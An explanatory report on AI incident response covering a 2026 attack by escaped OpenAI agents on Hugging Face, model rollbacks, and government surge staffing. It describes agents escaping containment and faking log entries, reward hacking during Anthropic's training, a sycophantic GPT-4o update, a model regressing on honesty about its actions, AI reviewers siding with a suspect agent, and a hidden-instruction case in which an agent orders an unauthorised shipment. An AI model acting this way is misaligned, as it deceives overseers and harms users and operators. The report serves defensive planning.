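OpenAI also lent Wijk and colleagues GPT-5.6 Sol, which had powered about 5% of the agents in the attack, to do the analysis. They noticed no lies in its work but weren't confident they would have caught any. An outside investigator can reasonably use a developer's machines for bulk reading, but should then recheck a sample with an unrelated model on machines the developer doesn't control.

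### Why Hugging Face used its own model

Hugging Face's main difficulty in July was finding a model that would accept its attack log, rather than getting enough computing power. If each of the log's 17,000 events came to 1,000 tokens, a model at the assumed price could read the whole log for about $50. A proper analysis takes many passes, but even 100 would cost only $5,000.

The company first tried leading commercial models through their providers' online services. The log contained real attack commands and code for exploiting software flaws, and the providers' safeguards blocked it because, in Hugging Face's words, they "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker". By contrast, OpenAI had turned down the safeguards on the models that carried out the attack, to measure their full ability.

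Hugging Face then switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI that anyone can download and run. Running it on Hugging Face's own machines removed the risk that a provider would refuse its requests and kept the attack data, including stolen credentials, inside the company. Hugging Face now advises others to choose and test such a model before an incident. One reader of its announcement claimed that four Sparks, small desktop AI computers, could run GLM-5.2 well enough for this work. If so, many small firms could run it themselves.

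SecureWorld's *When AI Guardrails Cut Both Ways* (2026) quoted the view of Diana Kelley, security chief at Noma Security, that no leading provider offered genuine responders a verified way past its safeguards. This is slightly too strong, because OpenAI had a trusted-access programme, which it brought Hugging Face into after the attack, and Anthropic gives some partners access to Mythos 5 without its cybersecurity safeguards. But OpenAI's offer came late. In a statement quoted in TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI models escaped containment, hacked major AI application library* (2026), OpenAI said Hugging Face had already begun its reconstruction with open models when the two teams connected.

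Providers have good reason to be careful, since an attacker can also claim to be investigating an attack. Checking responders' identities in advance would address much of this concern. Even an invitation may not be enough without technical preparation. Wijk and colleagues were working in OpenAI's offices, but its safeguards hindered their work until OpenAI gave them a version of Sol without those filters. An organisation should enrol with at least one provider and also keep a model of its own, because either arrangement could fail.

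### Logs, tools and old models

By mid-August, Wijk and colleagues had plenty of computing power but could not run the model behind about 95% of the attacking agents. OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it, and said its own researchers couldn't use it either. Securing a dangerous model this way is sensible, but it also prevents reruns like Anthropic's. A developer could instead keep one copy that a few named people can start on an isolated machine.

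Their transcripts also lacked timestamps for individual actions. OpenAI said it could not reconstruct the timestamps with the time and computing power available, so the investigators developed a way to estimate them and checked it against 20 exact ones. Most transcripts were missing a little of the agent's activity, often because its sandbox had restarted, and about 7% contained fake entries that agents had written as experiments.

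Better logs would have saved some of this work and needed little storage. At about four bytes per token, all the text in the basic search example takes up 56 gigabytes, which fits on a laptop. A developer should record the time of every action and keep a copy of the logs where agents can't alter it. The developer also needs an index of every transcript, since even the fastest search will miss any that are left out of it.

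Evaluation tools are harder to prepare, because developers can't write a test for a failure they haven't imagined. Anthropic had never run a cybersecurity exercise that mixed signs of a simulation with signs of the real world and could not be solved within its limits, though it has since added one. Developers can keep ready the equipment for building tests quickly, such as simulated websites and software that restarts a model from any point in a transcript.

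### What government evaluators have

Britain's AI Security Institute has more than 100 technical specialists. In *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, a ministerial statement of 12 October, Narayan (2026) said that the government had been working with developers and the US government to retain the institute's access to the most powerful models before release. At the time, the institute was testing Google's Gemini 4 Argon. This access can include models without their usual safeguards, as it did in the institute's August incident, when it was running Mythos 5 without them.

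Narayan also announced a specialist capability, still being planned, to respond to major incidents involving agents. He gave no figure for the institute's computing power. Any government could afford the basic search, but checking the flagged transcripts would occupy 44 people, a large part of the institute's technical staff. If the model flagged 5% of the transcripts, checking them would take about twice as many specialists as the institute has.

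In the United States, NIST's evaluators signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in 2024 for access to new models before and after release. Those agreements were for research and testing. Investigators need more after an incident, including old transcripts and withdrawn models. The proposed national computing reserve could supply machines but would not by itself give investigators access to a developer's records.

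Evaluators can also lose access to a model when they most need it. Anthropic's pause in cybersecurity testing included outside testers of its unreleased models, who had resumed testing by 31 August. The pause was reasonable, but a government that can reach a model only through its developer could be shut out in the first days of an incident.

An existing relationship with a developer doesn't guarantee quick access either. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR more direct access to non-public information than outside evaluators had received before. METR still took eight days after OpenAI's admission in July to reach an agreement with OpenAI, and weeks to reach one with Anthropic. Government evaluators could avoid some of that delay by agreeing now on emergency terms that cover transcripts, withdrawn models and a minimum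 number of tokens per minute.

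## Rolling back, shutting down and falling back

While investigators read transcripts, the faulty model may still be answering users or running agents. A developer can return to an earlier version, shut the service down or move users to a substitute, and a serious incident may require all three. Engineers do much the same work whether their company chose to act or a government ordered it to.

### From alarm to restart

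The table divides the work into seven steps. It draws partly on the *AI Incident Response Framework* (2026) from the Coalition for Secure AI, an industry group. The framework recommends secure backups of models, regular practice in restoring them and a gradual return to service.

| Step | What responders do | What must exist beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| Detect | Confirm the fault and find which versions show it | A record of which version handled each request |
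| Stop new actions | Switch off the agent's tools or pause its machine | A control that the agent cannot reach |
| Revoke access | Cancel the keys, passwords and accounts it could use | An up-to-date list of them |
| Preserve evidence | Copy the logs, settings, memory and model | Storage outside the affected system |
| Restore a known version | Load an earlier model with its own prompts and software | A checkpoint, compatible software and machines to run them |
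| Check it | Try to reproduce the fault | Test equipment and someone who may approve a restart |
| Resume in stages | Serve a few users, then more | A way to split traffic, and a substitute for those still waiting |

The Coalition for Secure AI advises taking forensic copies before containment, but responders may have to contain the agent first. An agent that is reading passwords, for example, will read more of them while someone makes the copy. Pausing the agent's machine and then copying it usually avoids having to choose between the two. The copy can matter a great deal, as it did when OpenAI traced the Hugging Face attack to its own models.

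Stopping an agent can also do damage. In NIST's *Speakers, Presenters, Panelists*, a guide to the May workshop, Saul describes having to choose between killing an agent mid-task, rolling back a model and isolating a database that other systems need. If an agent is halfway through moving customer records, killing it may leave the records split between two places. Its operator should work out in advance at which points in a task the agent can safely stop.

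A known version of a chat service includes the model, its system prompt (the standing instructions it receives before each conversation), its tools and settings, and the software that connects them. A developer needs to save all these parts together, because an old model running with new prompts may be a combination nobody has tested.

Storing old model versions costs less than keeping them available to users. In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025), Anthropic promised to keep the weights (the numbers that training produces) of every model it releases for at least as long as the company exists, and called this a low-cost step. The cost of keeping models available, however, rises roughly in line with the number in service. Anthropic retired Claude Opus 3 in January 2026 but still offers it to paying users, according to *An update on our model deprecation commitments for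 Claude Opus 3*. It has not promised to do the same for other models. A planner should therefore check which old versions could serve users today, since some may exist only as stored files.

### OpenAI's flattering update

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main ChatGPT model, over 24 and 25 April 2025. The new version flattered people, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. ChatGPT had about 500 million users at the time, according to Neowin's *OpenAI rolls back GPT-4o update after backlash, explains what went wrong* (2025).

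According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company knew by Sunday that it had a problem with ChatGPT. Late that night engineers changed the system prompt as a temporary fix, which quickly reduced much of the harm. They started a full rollback on Monday 28 April, after users had spent a weekend with the faulty model, and took about 24 hours to complete it because they wanted to keep the service stable. The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025) reported that free users got the old version back first and that OpenAI expected to finish restoring it for paying users later on 29 April.

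Before the release, some of OpenAI's expert testers warned that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. But the automated tests looked good, and a small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. None of the tests OpenAI required before release measured sycophancy, the tendency to please users at the expense of honesty. OpenAI released the model based on the test results and user feedback, and later called this the wrong decision.

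The user trial was unlikely to catch this fault. OpenAI had added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believes this helped weaken the main reward that had kept flattery in check. Its trials also relied partly on the same kind of ratings, and a model that has learned to win approval will tend to score well on them. Releasing the model more slowly would not have helped much if OpenAI had watched the same ratings.

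Afterwards OpenAI said it would block releases over issues such as deception, reliability or personality, even if the only evidence was testers' impressions. It also added sycophancy tests, planned an early trial for users who wanted to give feedback, and promised to announce even small updates.

In September 2026 OpenAI cancelled the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. The model had got worse at being honest about its actions and at asking permission, according to Pearl (2026), in *OpenAI Cancels Release of GPT-6.1 Astra Because It 'Regressed' on Safety*. OpenAI had promised in 2025 to make this kind of decision, though nobody outside the company can tell whether the promise caused it. Cancelling the release was easier than a rollback because users stayed on the model they had.

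### Anthropic's discarded training days

A developer can also roll back a model during training. In February 2026 Anthropic was training Mythos Preview by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for doing well. Staff noticed the model writing notes to "the reviewer" in its code, even on tasks that mentioned no reviewer. It was also adding excessive disclaimers to collect a reward meant for honesty. Both were signs of reward hacking, or earning the reward without properly doing the task.

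Anthropic threw away three days of training and resumed from a checkpoint saved before the model had learned these habits. It also changed the training environments, the practice tasks and the software that scores them. Otherwise the model would probably have learned the same habits again.

A training rollback requires a checkpoint from before the fault began, and it costs more the longer the fault goes unnoticed. Assume, for illustration, that a full checkpoint takes up 16 terabytes, storage costs $20 per terabyte a month, and training uses 10,000 chips at $3 an hour each. Keeping hourly checkpoints for two days and daily ones for three months would mean storing about 138, for roughly $44,000 a month. Repeating three days of training would cost about $2.2 million. Deleting old checkpoints early would therefore save little compared with the cost of the training the developer might have to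 repeat.

By spring, Anthropic was creating environments faster than it could check them. It had also found that some runs had accidentally trained on the model's written reasoning, which could teach a model to hide what it is thinking. In April it began a freeze of about a month on all changes to the environments used in its main training. During the freeze, staff rebuilt the underlying software and the review process, and the people who had made each environment tested and repaired it.

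During the freeze, Anthropic flagged over 10% of these environments and put them back only after fixing them. That is a large share, although the faults included broken tasks and wrong settings as well as opportunities to cheat. The three-day rollback dealt with one model's bad habits, and the freeze was meant to repair the process that produced them. A month was evidently not long enough to finish that repair, since some bad environments still got through.

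### CrowdStrike's 78 minutes

CrowdStrike, the security firm that OpenAI later hired, released a faulty update for Windows computers at 04:09 UTC on 19 July 2024 and withdrew it 78 minutes later, according to its *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024). By then the update had reached about 8.5 million devices, many of which crashed and restarted repeatedly, according to TechTarget (2024). The Independent's *CrowdStrike reveals ‘root cause’ of global Microsoft meltdown* reported that television stations went off air, airlines had disruptions and hospitals cancelled appointments.

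Withdrawing the update protected computers that had not yet received it. Many computers that kept crashing could not stay on long enough to download the correction, so someone had to start each one in a recovery mode and delete the faulty file by hand. Assuming half of the 8.5 million computers needed 15 minutes each, the repairs would have taken about a million hours of work. In *Channel File 291 Incident* (2024), CrowdStrike thanked customers and partners for working round the clock.

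Ten days after the failure, about 99% of the company's Windows installations were online, according to CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024). The figure makes recovery look faster than it was because it includes computers that never crashed.

Customers could already choose to run an older version of CrowdStrike's main software, up to two releases behind. This gave them little protection, because the faulty file was a separate kind of update that went to every version since February. CrowdStrike had released the main software in stages, but not these files. It has since begun sending them to a small group first and waiting before widening the release. If it had first sent the July file to 1% of the same computers and withdrawn it just as fast, about 85,000 computers would have received it.

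A short wait between rollout stages would have been enough to catch a crash, which is obvious within minutes. OpenAI needed a weekend to recognise that its new model was flattering users, even with every user on it. A developer should make each stage long enough for the fault to be noticed, but that time is hard to estimate for faults nobody has imagined.

Most chatbots run on the developer's own machines, which makes them easier to restore than the 8.5 million scattered computers in the CrowdStrike outage. Models that run on phones, in vehicles or on customers' own servers are closer to the CrowdStrike case.

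### Where rollback fails

An older model may have the same fault as the one it replaces. In August and September 2025, three overlapping faults in Anthropic's serving systems made its models' answers worse. InfoQ (2025) reported that one fault affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 at the worst hour, and that others affected Opus 4, Opus 4.1 and Haiku 3.5. Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025) shows that one fault also affected Opus 3, which was then about 18 months old, so switching to an older model on the same machines might not have helped.

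An older model can behave worse than a newer one, as Mythos 5 did in Anthropic's simulations. Responders should test the old version for the new fault before they restore it, even if the test is crude.

A developer cannot recall weights that people have downloaded. After the GPT-4o rollback, Roetzer of the Marketing AI Institute pointed out that OpenAI could not have rolled back an open model. The developer can publish a corrected version and warn people about the old one, but anyone can keep using it. Users also benefit, because no supplier can withdraw a model they depend on.

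Rolling back an agent does not undo what it has done outside the system. Japan AISI's *Approach Book for AI Incident Response* (2026) describes a hypothetical case in which a planning agent reads a report containing hidden instructions and orders an unauthorised shipment at night, and the goods leave before anyone notices. An operator needs a list of the agent's actions outside the system and a way to deal with each, such as cancelling an order or warning whoever received a false message. Delaying hard-to-reverse actions by even an hour would give people a chance to step in.

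Users may also have come to depend on the new version. Anthropic began adjusting its coding tool, Claude Code, a few weeks before it released Opus 4.7, and customers make similar adjustments to their own software. A rollback can also remove abilities that people now rely on. In a test by Anthropic, Opus 4.7 found a bug that the company's reviewers and Opus 4.6 had both missed. A company that used Opus 4.7 to check its code would be less safe after a rollback, at least in that respect.

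### A plan for the weeks of waiting

Rollback is hardest when nobody knows which change caused the trouble. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes such a case from the spring of 2026. Users complained that the tool had become worse, and Anthropic eventually found three separate causes:

- On 4 March it reduced how long the models reasoned by default, because long reasoning could make the tool seem frozen. It reversed this on 7 April.
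- On 26 March a bug began deleting the models' earlier reasoning in some sessions. Anthropic fixed it on 10 April.
- On 16 April it told the models to keep their answers short. This reduced scores on one test by 3% for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic removed the instruction on 20 April.

The company had started investigating in early March, but its own tests did not reproduce the problems at first, and two unrelated experiments made the bug harder to find. In late March two of the faults were active at once. If engineers had undone only one, users would still have complained about the other, and the engineers could easily have concluded that they had undone the wrong change. Returning to the whole February version would probably have removed both faults, but it would also have brought back the delays that the first change was meant to fix.

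In *AI Incident Response Guidebook*, a presentation for In-Q-Tel, Brennen (2026) argues that it can take weeks to understand why an AI system failed, so every system needs a short-term plan before deployment for containing it during those weeks. She also wants organisations to settle who makes decisions, how to reproduce an incident, and when to keep watching a suspicious system instead of stopping it.

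Microsoft suggests that responders block known bad inputs and restrict access in the first hour, extend these measures to similar cases within 24 hours, and repair the source over the following days or weeks. The first two stages do not require a full explanation of what went wrong. In separate guidance, Microsoft warns that an investigation may never find a single defect and that the response should not stall while the investigation continues.

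For example, a shop might use an agent to answer complaints and issue refunds. Its containment plan could look like this:

- Within an hour, the manager on duty removes the agent's power to pay refunds. It can still draft replies.
- Within a day, staff take over refunds above $100, and an earlier version of the agent handles smaller ones with a daily limit.
- After a week without an explanation, a named director decides whether to continue, restrict the agent further or shut it down, and reviews that decision every week.

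This plan is invented, but it has features that a real one needs. It names who decides, gives them an option between full service and none, and prevents a temporary measure from becoming permanent because everyone forgot it. The shop should also check that it could sustain the measures for seven weeks, about as long as the Claude Code faults lasted, since staff who can cover refunds for a weekend may not be able to do it for that long.

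A containment plan will sometimes restrict a system that turns out to be harmless. This does little harm when the system is a refund agent, but restricting one that helps doctors find urgent cases could do more harm than the suspected fault. The plan for such a system needs a substitute as well as a way to stop it.

### The price of an old version

A developer with a saved copy of an old model still has to decide whether to keep it running. Suppose the developer earns $30 billion a year, the rate Fortune (2026) reported for Anthropic in April, or about $3.4 million an hour. The other figures in this example are assumptions: an outage halves that income, a chip costs $3 an hour, serving every user takes 10,000 chips, storage costs $20 per terabyte a month, and the saved model takes up two terabytes.

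| Arrangement | Yearly cost | Length of an outage | Income lost per outage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saved copy only | About $500 | 24 hours | $41 million |
| Saved copy and 500 chips running the old version | $13 million | 4 hours | $7 million |
| Full duplicate on 10,000 chips | $263 million | 1 hour | $2 million |

The 500 chips save about $34 million per outage, so they pay for themselves if the developer has at least one outage about every two and a half years. Running the old version on them also confirms every day that it still works, and once engineers withdraw the faulty model, they can expand the old one onto the freed machines. The full duplicate costs an extra $250 million a year and saves only another $5 million per outage, so it would take nearly 50 outages a year to justify it.

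The example counts only the developer's lost income. Users' losses may be much larger, especially in hospitals. A calculation based on outages would also have missed the harm in the GPT-4o episode, which came from the model's answers while the service stayed up.

### Substitutes for critical users

The 500 chips could carry about 5% of normal traffic from the first minutes of an outage. Hospitals, emergency services and others who cannot wait should get this capacity first. The developer needs to list these customers before an outage and keep the list short, since any customer could argue for a place on it.

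Critical users should still have a substitute that the developer does not control. One option is a model from another company on a different cloud service, tested with the user's own prompts, although that company may run short of capacity if many customers switch at once. Where decisions follow clear rules, an ordinary program may be a better substitute because, although it will do less, it is unlikely to share the model's faults.

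The last resort is to do the work by hand. Suppose a hospital uses a model to sort 2,000 patient messages a day, and a nurse can sort 100. Replacing the model would take 20 nurses. If the hospital can spare only five, they can read 500 messages a day. The hospital then needs a simple way to choose which ones, such as a button for patients to mark a message as urgent. Some patients will misjudge this, so the hospital also needs a telephone number for people who get no reply. Nurses who have not sorted messages for a year will be slower than the estimate, and the hospital should have them do it for a day every few months to measure how much slower they are.

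## Extra staff at short notice

A government facing an AI emergency would mostly need people who work for somebody else, whereas a hospital can ask its own nurses to take over from a failed model. *Building AI Surge Capacity* (O'Brien, Williams et al., November 2025) examines how quickly the US government could bring such people in.

The team interviewed current and former officials and outside experts, and searched public records to find out where AI security specialists work. They compared hiring laws on whom an agency can hire, how, how fast, who pays, what work the person may do, and whom the ethics rules exclude. They also described seven possible crises, such as an enemy triggering a hidden backdoor in an AI system that helps run the power grid.

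Most of the expertise appears to be outside government. NIST's AI testing centre had just over 20 staff. The Department of Homeland Security hired about 50 AI specialists in 2024, but some later resigned or accepted an offer to leave. Nobody, even inside the government, had a complete list of AI specialists with security clearance, so these findings are informed estimates.

### Months to hire

Even the fast hiring routes, which skip the usual competition for government jobs, routinely take three to six months. A Secret clearance typically takes several months, roughly in parallel with the hiring, and a Top Secret clearance with access to the most sensitive intelligence takes from six months to over a year. New staff then usually wait a few weeks for a badge, a computer and access to files. If the government had started a three-month hire on 19 July, when OpenAI's responders got their last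 alert, the new expert would have arrived in mid-October, about seven weeks after OpenAI published its full report.

The team judged three legal routes the most promising.

Exchange appointments under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act let an agency borrow someone from a university, a nonprofit or a federally funded research centre. The lender can keep paying some or all of the salary, so the expert may cost the government nothing. METR and Redwood Research could probably lend people this way, but companies and independent researchers aren't eligible. Each loan needs an agreement between the agency and the lender, and the lender can end it at any time, as a university may well do if its own systems are under attack.

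An agency can appoint people from any employer as experts or consultants. They can serve without government pay and keep their outside salary, and those who work only when needed can remain appointed indefinitely. However, they may not do work that the agency's regular employees do, or fill in during staff shortages. This makes them hard to use in a surge, because an agency that has five people investigating AI incidents and suddenly needs 50 is short of staff. The agency also has to check that each role stays within the rules, which could cause delays if it hired many people at once.

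Schedule A is a set of exceptions to normal hiring rules. One of them covers any "critical hiring need", including work that regular staff already do. O'Brien and colleagues think an agency could conceivably use it within days or a couple of weeks. These appointments last only 30 days and can be extended once for another 30, so someone hired in the first week of an investigation might have to leave before it ends. Another exception lets university staff serve for up to 130 working days a year. Under Schedule A, the government has to pay the salary itself.

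An agency could combine the routes, for example by using the critical-need exception for the first two months while it arranges longer loans from nonprofits. Every route still involves a wait for clearance, and all of them work far better if the agency completes the paperwork before an emergency. It can hire people on a "zero-hour" basis, so that they keep their normal jobs and work for the government only when it calls.

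### Six recommendations

O’Brien and colleagues make six proposals:

- Agencies should list the AI security specialists they already have, with their skills and clearances.
- The government should set up a National AI Reserve Corps, a pool of outside experts whom it has already vetted and cleared.
- Agencies should make more use of contracts, with clauses that let them redirect a contractor's staff in a crisis.
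- Congress should create a hiring route for AI emergencies, or open the exchange scheme to companies.
- Agencies should speed up clearances and treat past drug use more consistently.
- The government should recruit and train people who know how to hire AI specialists.

The team thinks only the reserve corps might be enough on its own. It is also the slowest to build, since it needs a host agency, money and preferably a new law. Agencies could draw up the lists and add the contract clauses within months, and the government's personnel office could create a new Schedule A exception without Congress. Starting with these makes sense because a reserve corps would need the same lists to know which skills to recruit.

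The proposals predate the incidents of 2026. O'Brien and colleagues planned for national security crises and considered only US citizens, the only people who can get a security clearance. But responders in that summer's incidents mostly read company logs and transcripts, which are confidential but not classified. Only the cryptographic discoveries in December clearly called for people with clearance. A reserve could therefore have a large group without clearance, open to foreign researchers, and a smaller group with it. Including foreign researchers would help a lot, since non-citizens received 59% of the AI-related doctorates that US universities awarded in 2022.

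### Four ways to find people

The table compares four arrangements. The starting times are rough and assume that the organisation has prepared.

| Arrangement | When people could start | Main weakness | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reassigning one's own staff | Hours to days | Their normal work stops | Anthropic did it in spring 2026 |
| Standing contracts | Days to weeks | The supplier may have promised the same people to others | Common in disaster relief |
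| Cleared reserve of outside experts | Days | Employers may refuse to release them | Proposed for AI |
| Volunteers | Unpredictable | Nobody has to come | Some use in cybersecurity |

### Reassigning one's own staff

In early April 2026, Anthropic's security team began a company-wide effort to strengthen the company's defences. Anthropic had concluded that its exposure was growing faster than its protection, partly because its new Mythos model was an attractive target for well-resourced attackers. It moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and some researchers temporarily left model training to work on safeguards. Product teams stopped developing most new features.

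Each team had to meet strict exit criteria before its members could go back to their old work. Most teams had met them by early summer. Exit criteria are a good idea for emergencies too, because without them managers will start asking for their people back as soon as the worst seems to be over.

Anthropic did this as prevention, before the July incidents, so it shows that a large developer can move many people but not that it can do so at short notice. Pay alone would have come to about $11.5 million, assuming an engineer costs $400,000 a year and the work took ten weeks. That excludes the cost of delayed products.

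Moving even 150 engineers also does little for a problem that nobody has assigned to them. The extra engineers worked on the dangers their leaders had in mind, cutting the number of accounts with access to sensitive systems and blocking outbound traffic from computing clusters by default. Anthropic later admitted that the effort had missed evaluations, especially those run by outside partners, where the July break-ins happened.

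Anthropic now has product engineers who have done security work on its own systems, and it could call them back much faster than it could train newcomers. Other developers could get the same benefit by rotating engineers through their response teams. If ten rotated through each quarter, 40 people would have some experience after a year. They could rebuild servers and trace credentials, though few could judge why a model had misbehaved.

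### Standing contracts

US agencies can sign a contract that fixes prices and terms in advance but leaves the quantity open, then place orders when they need people. The disaster agency FEMA has long used such contracts. Setting one up generally takes several months or more. Experts interviewed by the Institute for Law & AI and its partners said each later order takes weeks, and at worst one to two months. Staff hired this way could help explain an incident but would arrive too late to help stop it. A contract for AI emergencies should therefore also put named people on retainer and state how soon they must start.

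Contractors are exempt from some of the ethics rules that apply to government employees. However, they may not direct federal staff or make decisions for the government, and the agency must have enough expertise of its own to judge their work. An agency with no AI specialists therefore can't rely on contractors alone for incident response.

The European Union has a standing arrangement of this kind for cyberattacks. The Cyber Solidarity Act, in force since February 2025, created an EU Cybersecurity Reserve of incident response services from trusted private companies. National cyber authorities, EU institutions and some partner countries can call on it after a serious incident. In August 2025 the European Commission gave ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, €36 million to run the reserve for three years.

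At an assumed €2,000 per investigator per day, €12 million a year would buy 6,000 days of work. Split equally among the 27 member states, that is about 220 days each, enough for a team of ten to work for a month in each country. This would help if a few countries needed it, but would not be enough if most of them did at once.

If the EU has paid for services in advance and not used them, it can convert them into help with preventing and preparing for incidents. This rule would suit an AI reserve too. A developer that has bought 100 days of a forensic firm's time and has 40 left could use them to have its sandboxes checked, and the investigators would get to know its systems. The developer should wait until late in the contract year to convert the days, or they may be gone when an incident happens.

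The EU reserve is for cybersecurity incidents, which would probably include an AI agent breaking into a hospital's network, whatever the reason. It would not cover a chatbot giving patients dangerous advice, so Europe would need other experts for that.

### A cleared reserve of outside experts

Members of the proposed National AI Reserve Corps would keep their normal jobs at companies, universities and nonprofits. They would be vetted before any crisis and would train together perhaps twice a year, possibly alongside the big AI conferences that many would attend anyway. When called up, they would receive government pay and job protection similar to that of military reservists. They would serve as "special government employees", a status for people an agency expects to need for no more than 130 days a year. This status relaxes some ethics rules and lets them collect their normal salary on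 top of their government pay.

This would keep their skills current at little cost to the government, because they would spend most of the year working on the newest models. It should also reduce confusion. Former officials warned the team that civilian reserves are especially prone to poor coordination.

O'Brien and colleagues leave the choice of host agency open. The Department of Homeland Security has the most relevant emergency powers and already runs a surge force for disasters, but several researchers at leading AI companies said they would be less likely to join a programme it sponsored. NIST understands the technology but has little experience of crises. The Department of Energy has many scientists but a different main job, and a White House programme might not survive a change of priorities. Because joining would be voluntary, the researchers' reluctance should count for a lot. NIST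 could recruit and train the members while Homeland Security helped plan how to use them.

The biggest uncertainty is whether employers would release their staff. Anthropic, for example, would probably not have wanted to lend the government its best investigators in the week of its July search. A reserve should therefore recruit many more people than it needs. Suppose it needs ten people, and each member has a 60% chance of being free. With 17 members, it would get ten on average but would often fall short. It would need 21 members to have a 90% chance of getting at least ten, and more if many of them worked for the same company.

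### Volunteers

Since the 2010s, Michigan has had a Cyber Civilian Corps of volunteers who can help after a cyberattack. A 2017 state law set out how they may assist organisations and gave them some protection from lawsuits. A similar group could help the victims of escaped AI agents, such as a small company that has no security team and can't afford a forensic firm. Most of that work would be ordinary computer security, so the volunteers wouldn't need to be AI researchers.

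The US federal government generally may not accept unpaid work. The law makes exceptions for emergencies that threaten life or property, and for experts and consultants who waive their pay. Agencies seem to use the second exception sparingly. The Federal Trade Commission had two unpaid experts and consultants in fiscal years 2019 and 2020 and nine in 2021. Its inspector general found that it had no documented process for recruiting them.

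METR and Redwood Research investigated the OpenAI incident without payment, which shows how good unpaid help can be, but both are professional organisations with salaried staff and funders. Individual volunteers have jobs to return to, so a plan can reasonably use them to help small organisations affected by an incident over a weekend but shouldn't depend on them for weeks of work. Anyone who uses volunteers should agree on confidentiality, insurance and access to systems beforehand.

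### Britain's plan for agent incidents

On 12 October 2026 the British government said it would set up a specialist capability to respond to major incidents involving AI agents. Narayan told Parliament that the government had to be able to find out quickly what had gone wrong, contain the risks and support the people affected. Many plans leave out support for victims. The government is working on the capability with the AI Security Institute, the National Cyber Security Centre and the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport.

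The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), a press release from the same day, warned that an incident involving agents could be "quicker and wider" than the incidents governments are designed to handle, and concluded that Britain would need new expertise. But neither announcement gave staff numbers, a budget or a start date, and Narayan described the work as first steps towards a plan.

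The AI Security Institute's technical specialists are the obvious people to staff the new capability. They also test new models before release, and the government may want more testing during a serious incident. If the institute had to provide 30 of its roughly 100 specialists as responders, it would lose nearly a third of its testing capacity. The government's total capacity will therefore grow by much less than the new capability's headcount unless it hires or contracts more people.

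### The same names on several lists

*Prepared, Not Paralyzed* (2025), a report from the US think tank CNAS, describes technical expertise in advanced AI as concentrated in a handful of companies. A well-known researcher might be on her employer's emergency rota, in a government reserve and on a forensic firm's list of consultants. If three reserves of 20 people all drew on the same 30 experts, only 30 people would fill the 60 places.

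O'Brien and colleagues warn that US agencies could compete for the same experts because they don't share information about hiring. A shared register would help. Members would list all their commitments in order of priority, and each reserve would count only the people who had put it first. Organisers could also look for people who are on nobody's list, such as recent doctoral graduates or engineers at smaller companies, and pair each of them with a more experienced member during exercises.

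### Conflicts of interest

Staff at AI companies often receive part of their pay in shares. US criminal law bars government employees, including short-term ones, from taking part in matters that directly affect their own or their employer's financial interests. An OpenAI engineer with shares in the company couldn't investigate it for the government. An engineer from a rival might also be barred if the findings could lead customers to switch to her employer.

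Few people will sell their shares for three weeks of public service. The law also limits what they can do afterwards. Lawyers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology advise staff that anyone closely involved in a matter for the government can't work on the same matter when they return to the university. Someone who has spent years studying how models escape from sandboxes might reasonably decline a temporary government post.

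Restricting what company staff can see and decide would solve part of this. They could help to stop an agent or rebuild a system, while people from universities and nonprofits judged who was at fault. The reserve should check each member's shares and employer in advance and record which companies' incidents they can't work on, so that it doesn't discover during an emergency that the whole team owns stock in the same developer.

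A related dispute arose in Britain when Matt Clifford, the chair of the public research funding agency ARIA, took a senior role at Anthropic and planned to keep his public post. In a letter of 4 September, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (House of Commons, 2026), the science committee's chair, Chi Onwurah, called this a clear conflict of interest. She asked the government whether some conflicts were too serious to manage by having the person step aside from particular decisions. A reserve needs to answer the same question, because someone who has to step aside from every incident at the largest developers isn't much use.

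### Clearance

A first Top Secret clearance costs the US government a little over $5,000, so clearing 200 reserve members would cost about $1 million. That is cheap compared with almost any other part of a response. The main problem is the wait for clearance, which the government can avoid during an emergency by clearing members beforehand.

Agencies also apply the rules differently. Some tolerate almost no past drug use, while others disregard it after a few years. An expert with a valid clearance may wait weeks or months for another agency to accept it. Interim clearances can save several months, but some agencies let holders do so little that the clearances are hardly worth having. Agencies that expect to work together in an AI emergency should agree now to accept each other's clearances, and test this with a few real people.

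### Exhaustion and ageing skills

Keeping one post filled day and night takes 168 hours of work a week, or just over four people working 40 hours each. A response with five such posts needs 21 people. If a manager calls in all 21 on the first night, nobody will be rested for the second, so some should stay home or be sent home from the start.

OpenAI took ten days to shut down the last copy of its model and more than five weeks to publish its full account. Few people can work at an emergency pace for that long, so a reserve needs a second team that can take over after about a week. The handover will go better if the two teams overlap for a day and the first keeps a written record of what it has tried. Managers also need to protect people's time off afterwards, even though their normal work will have piled up.

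Reserve members' skills go out of date. An expert who left an AI company two years ago may never have worked with the kinds of agents that escaped in 2026. Fixed terms would let a reserve replace such people without embarrassment. If members served for three years, a reserve of 60 would need 20 new ones a year. Because clearances can take a year or more, it would have to start looking for replacements about 18 months before anyone left.

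### What AI agents can take over

AI agents already do much of the reading in an investigation, as they did for Hugging Face and Anthropic in July. They can also put events in order and draft notices to victims. In two British government pilots, teams used AI to find and address 1,352 vulnerabilities in 548 code repositories across 18 departments, according to Narayan. That work was preventive, but after a break-in the same tools could help find every other system with the flaw that the intruder used.

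People still have to decide whether to shut down a service that others depend on, persuade a stranger that their company has been hacked, and take responsibility for the findings. They also need to check the agents' work, because METR and Redwood Research found that AI reviewers can overlook data or side with the suspect agent. An investigating agent reads text that the intruder wrote, which could include instructions meant to mislead it. The agent should work on a copy of the evidence, without the ability to delete files or send messages.

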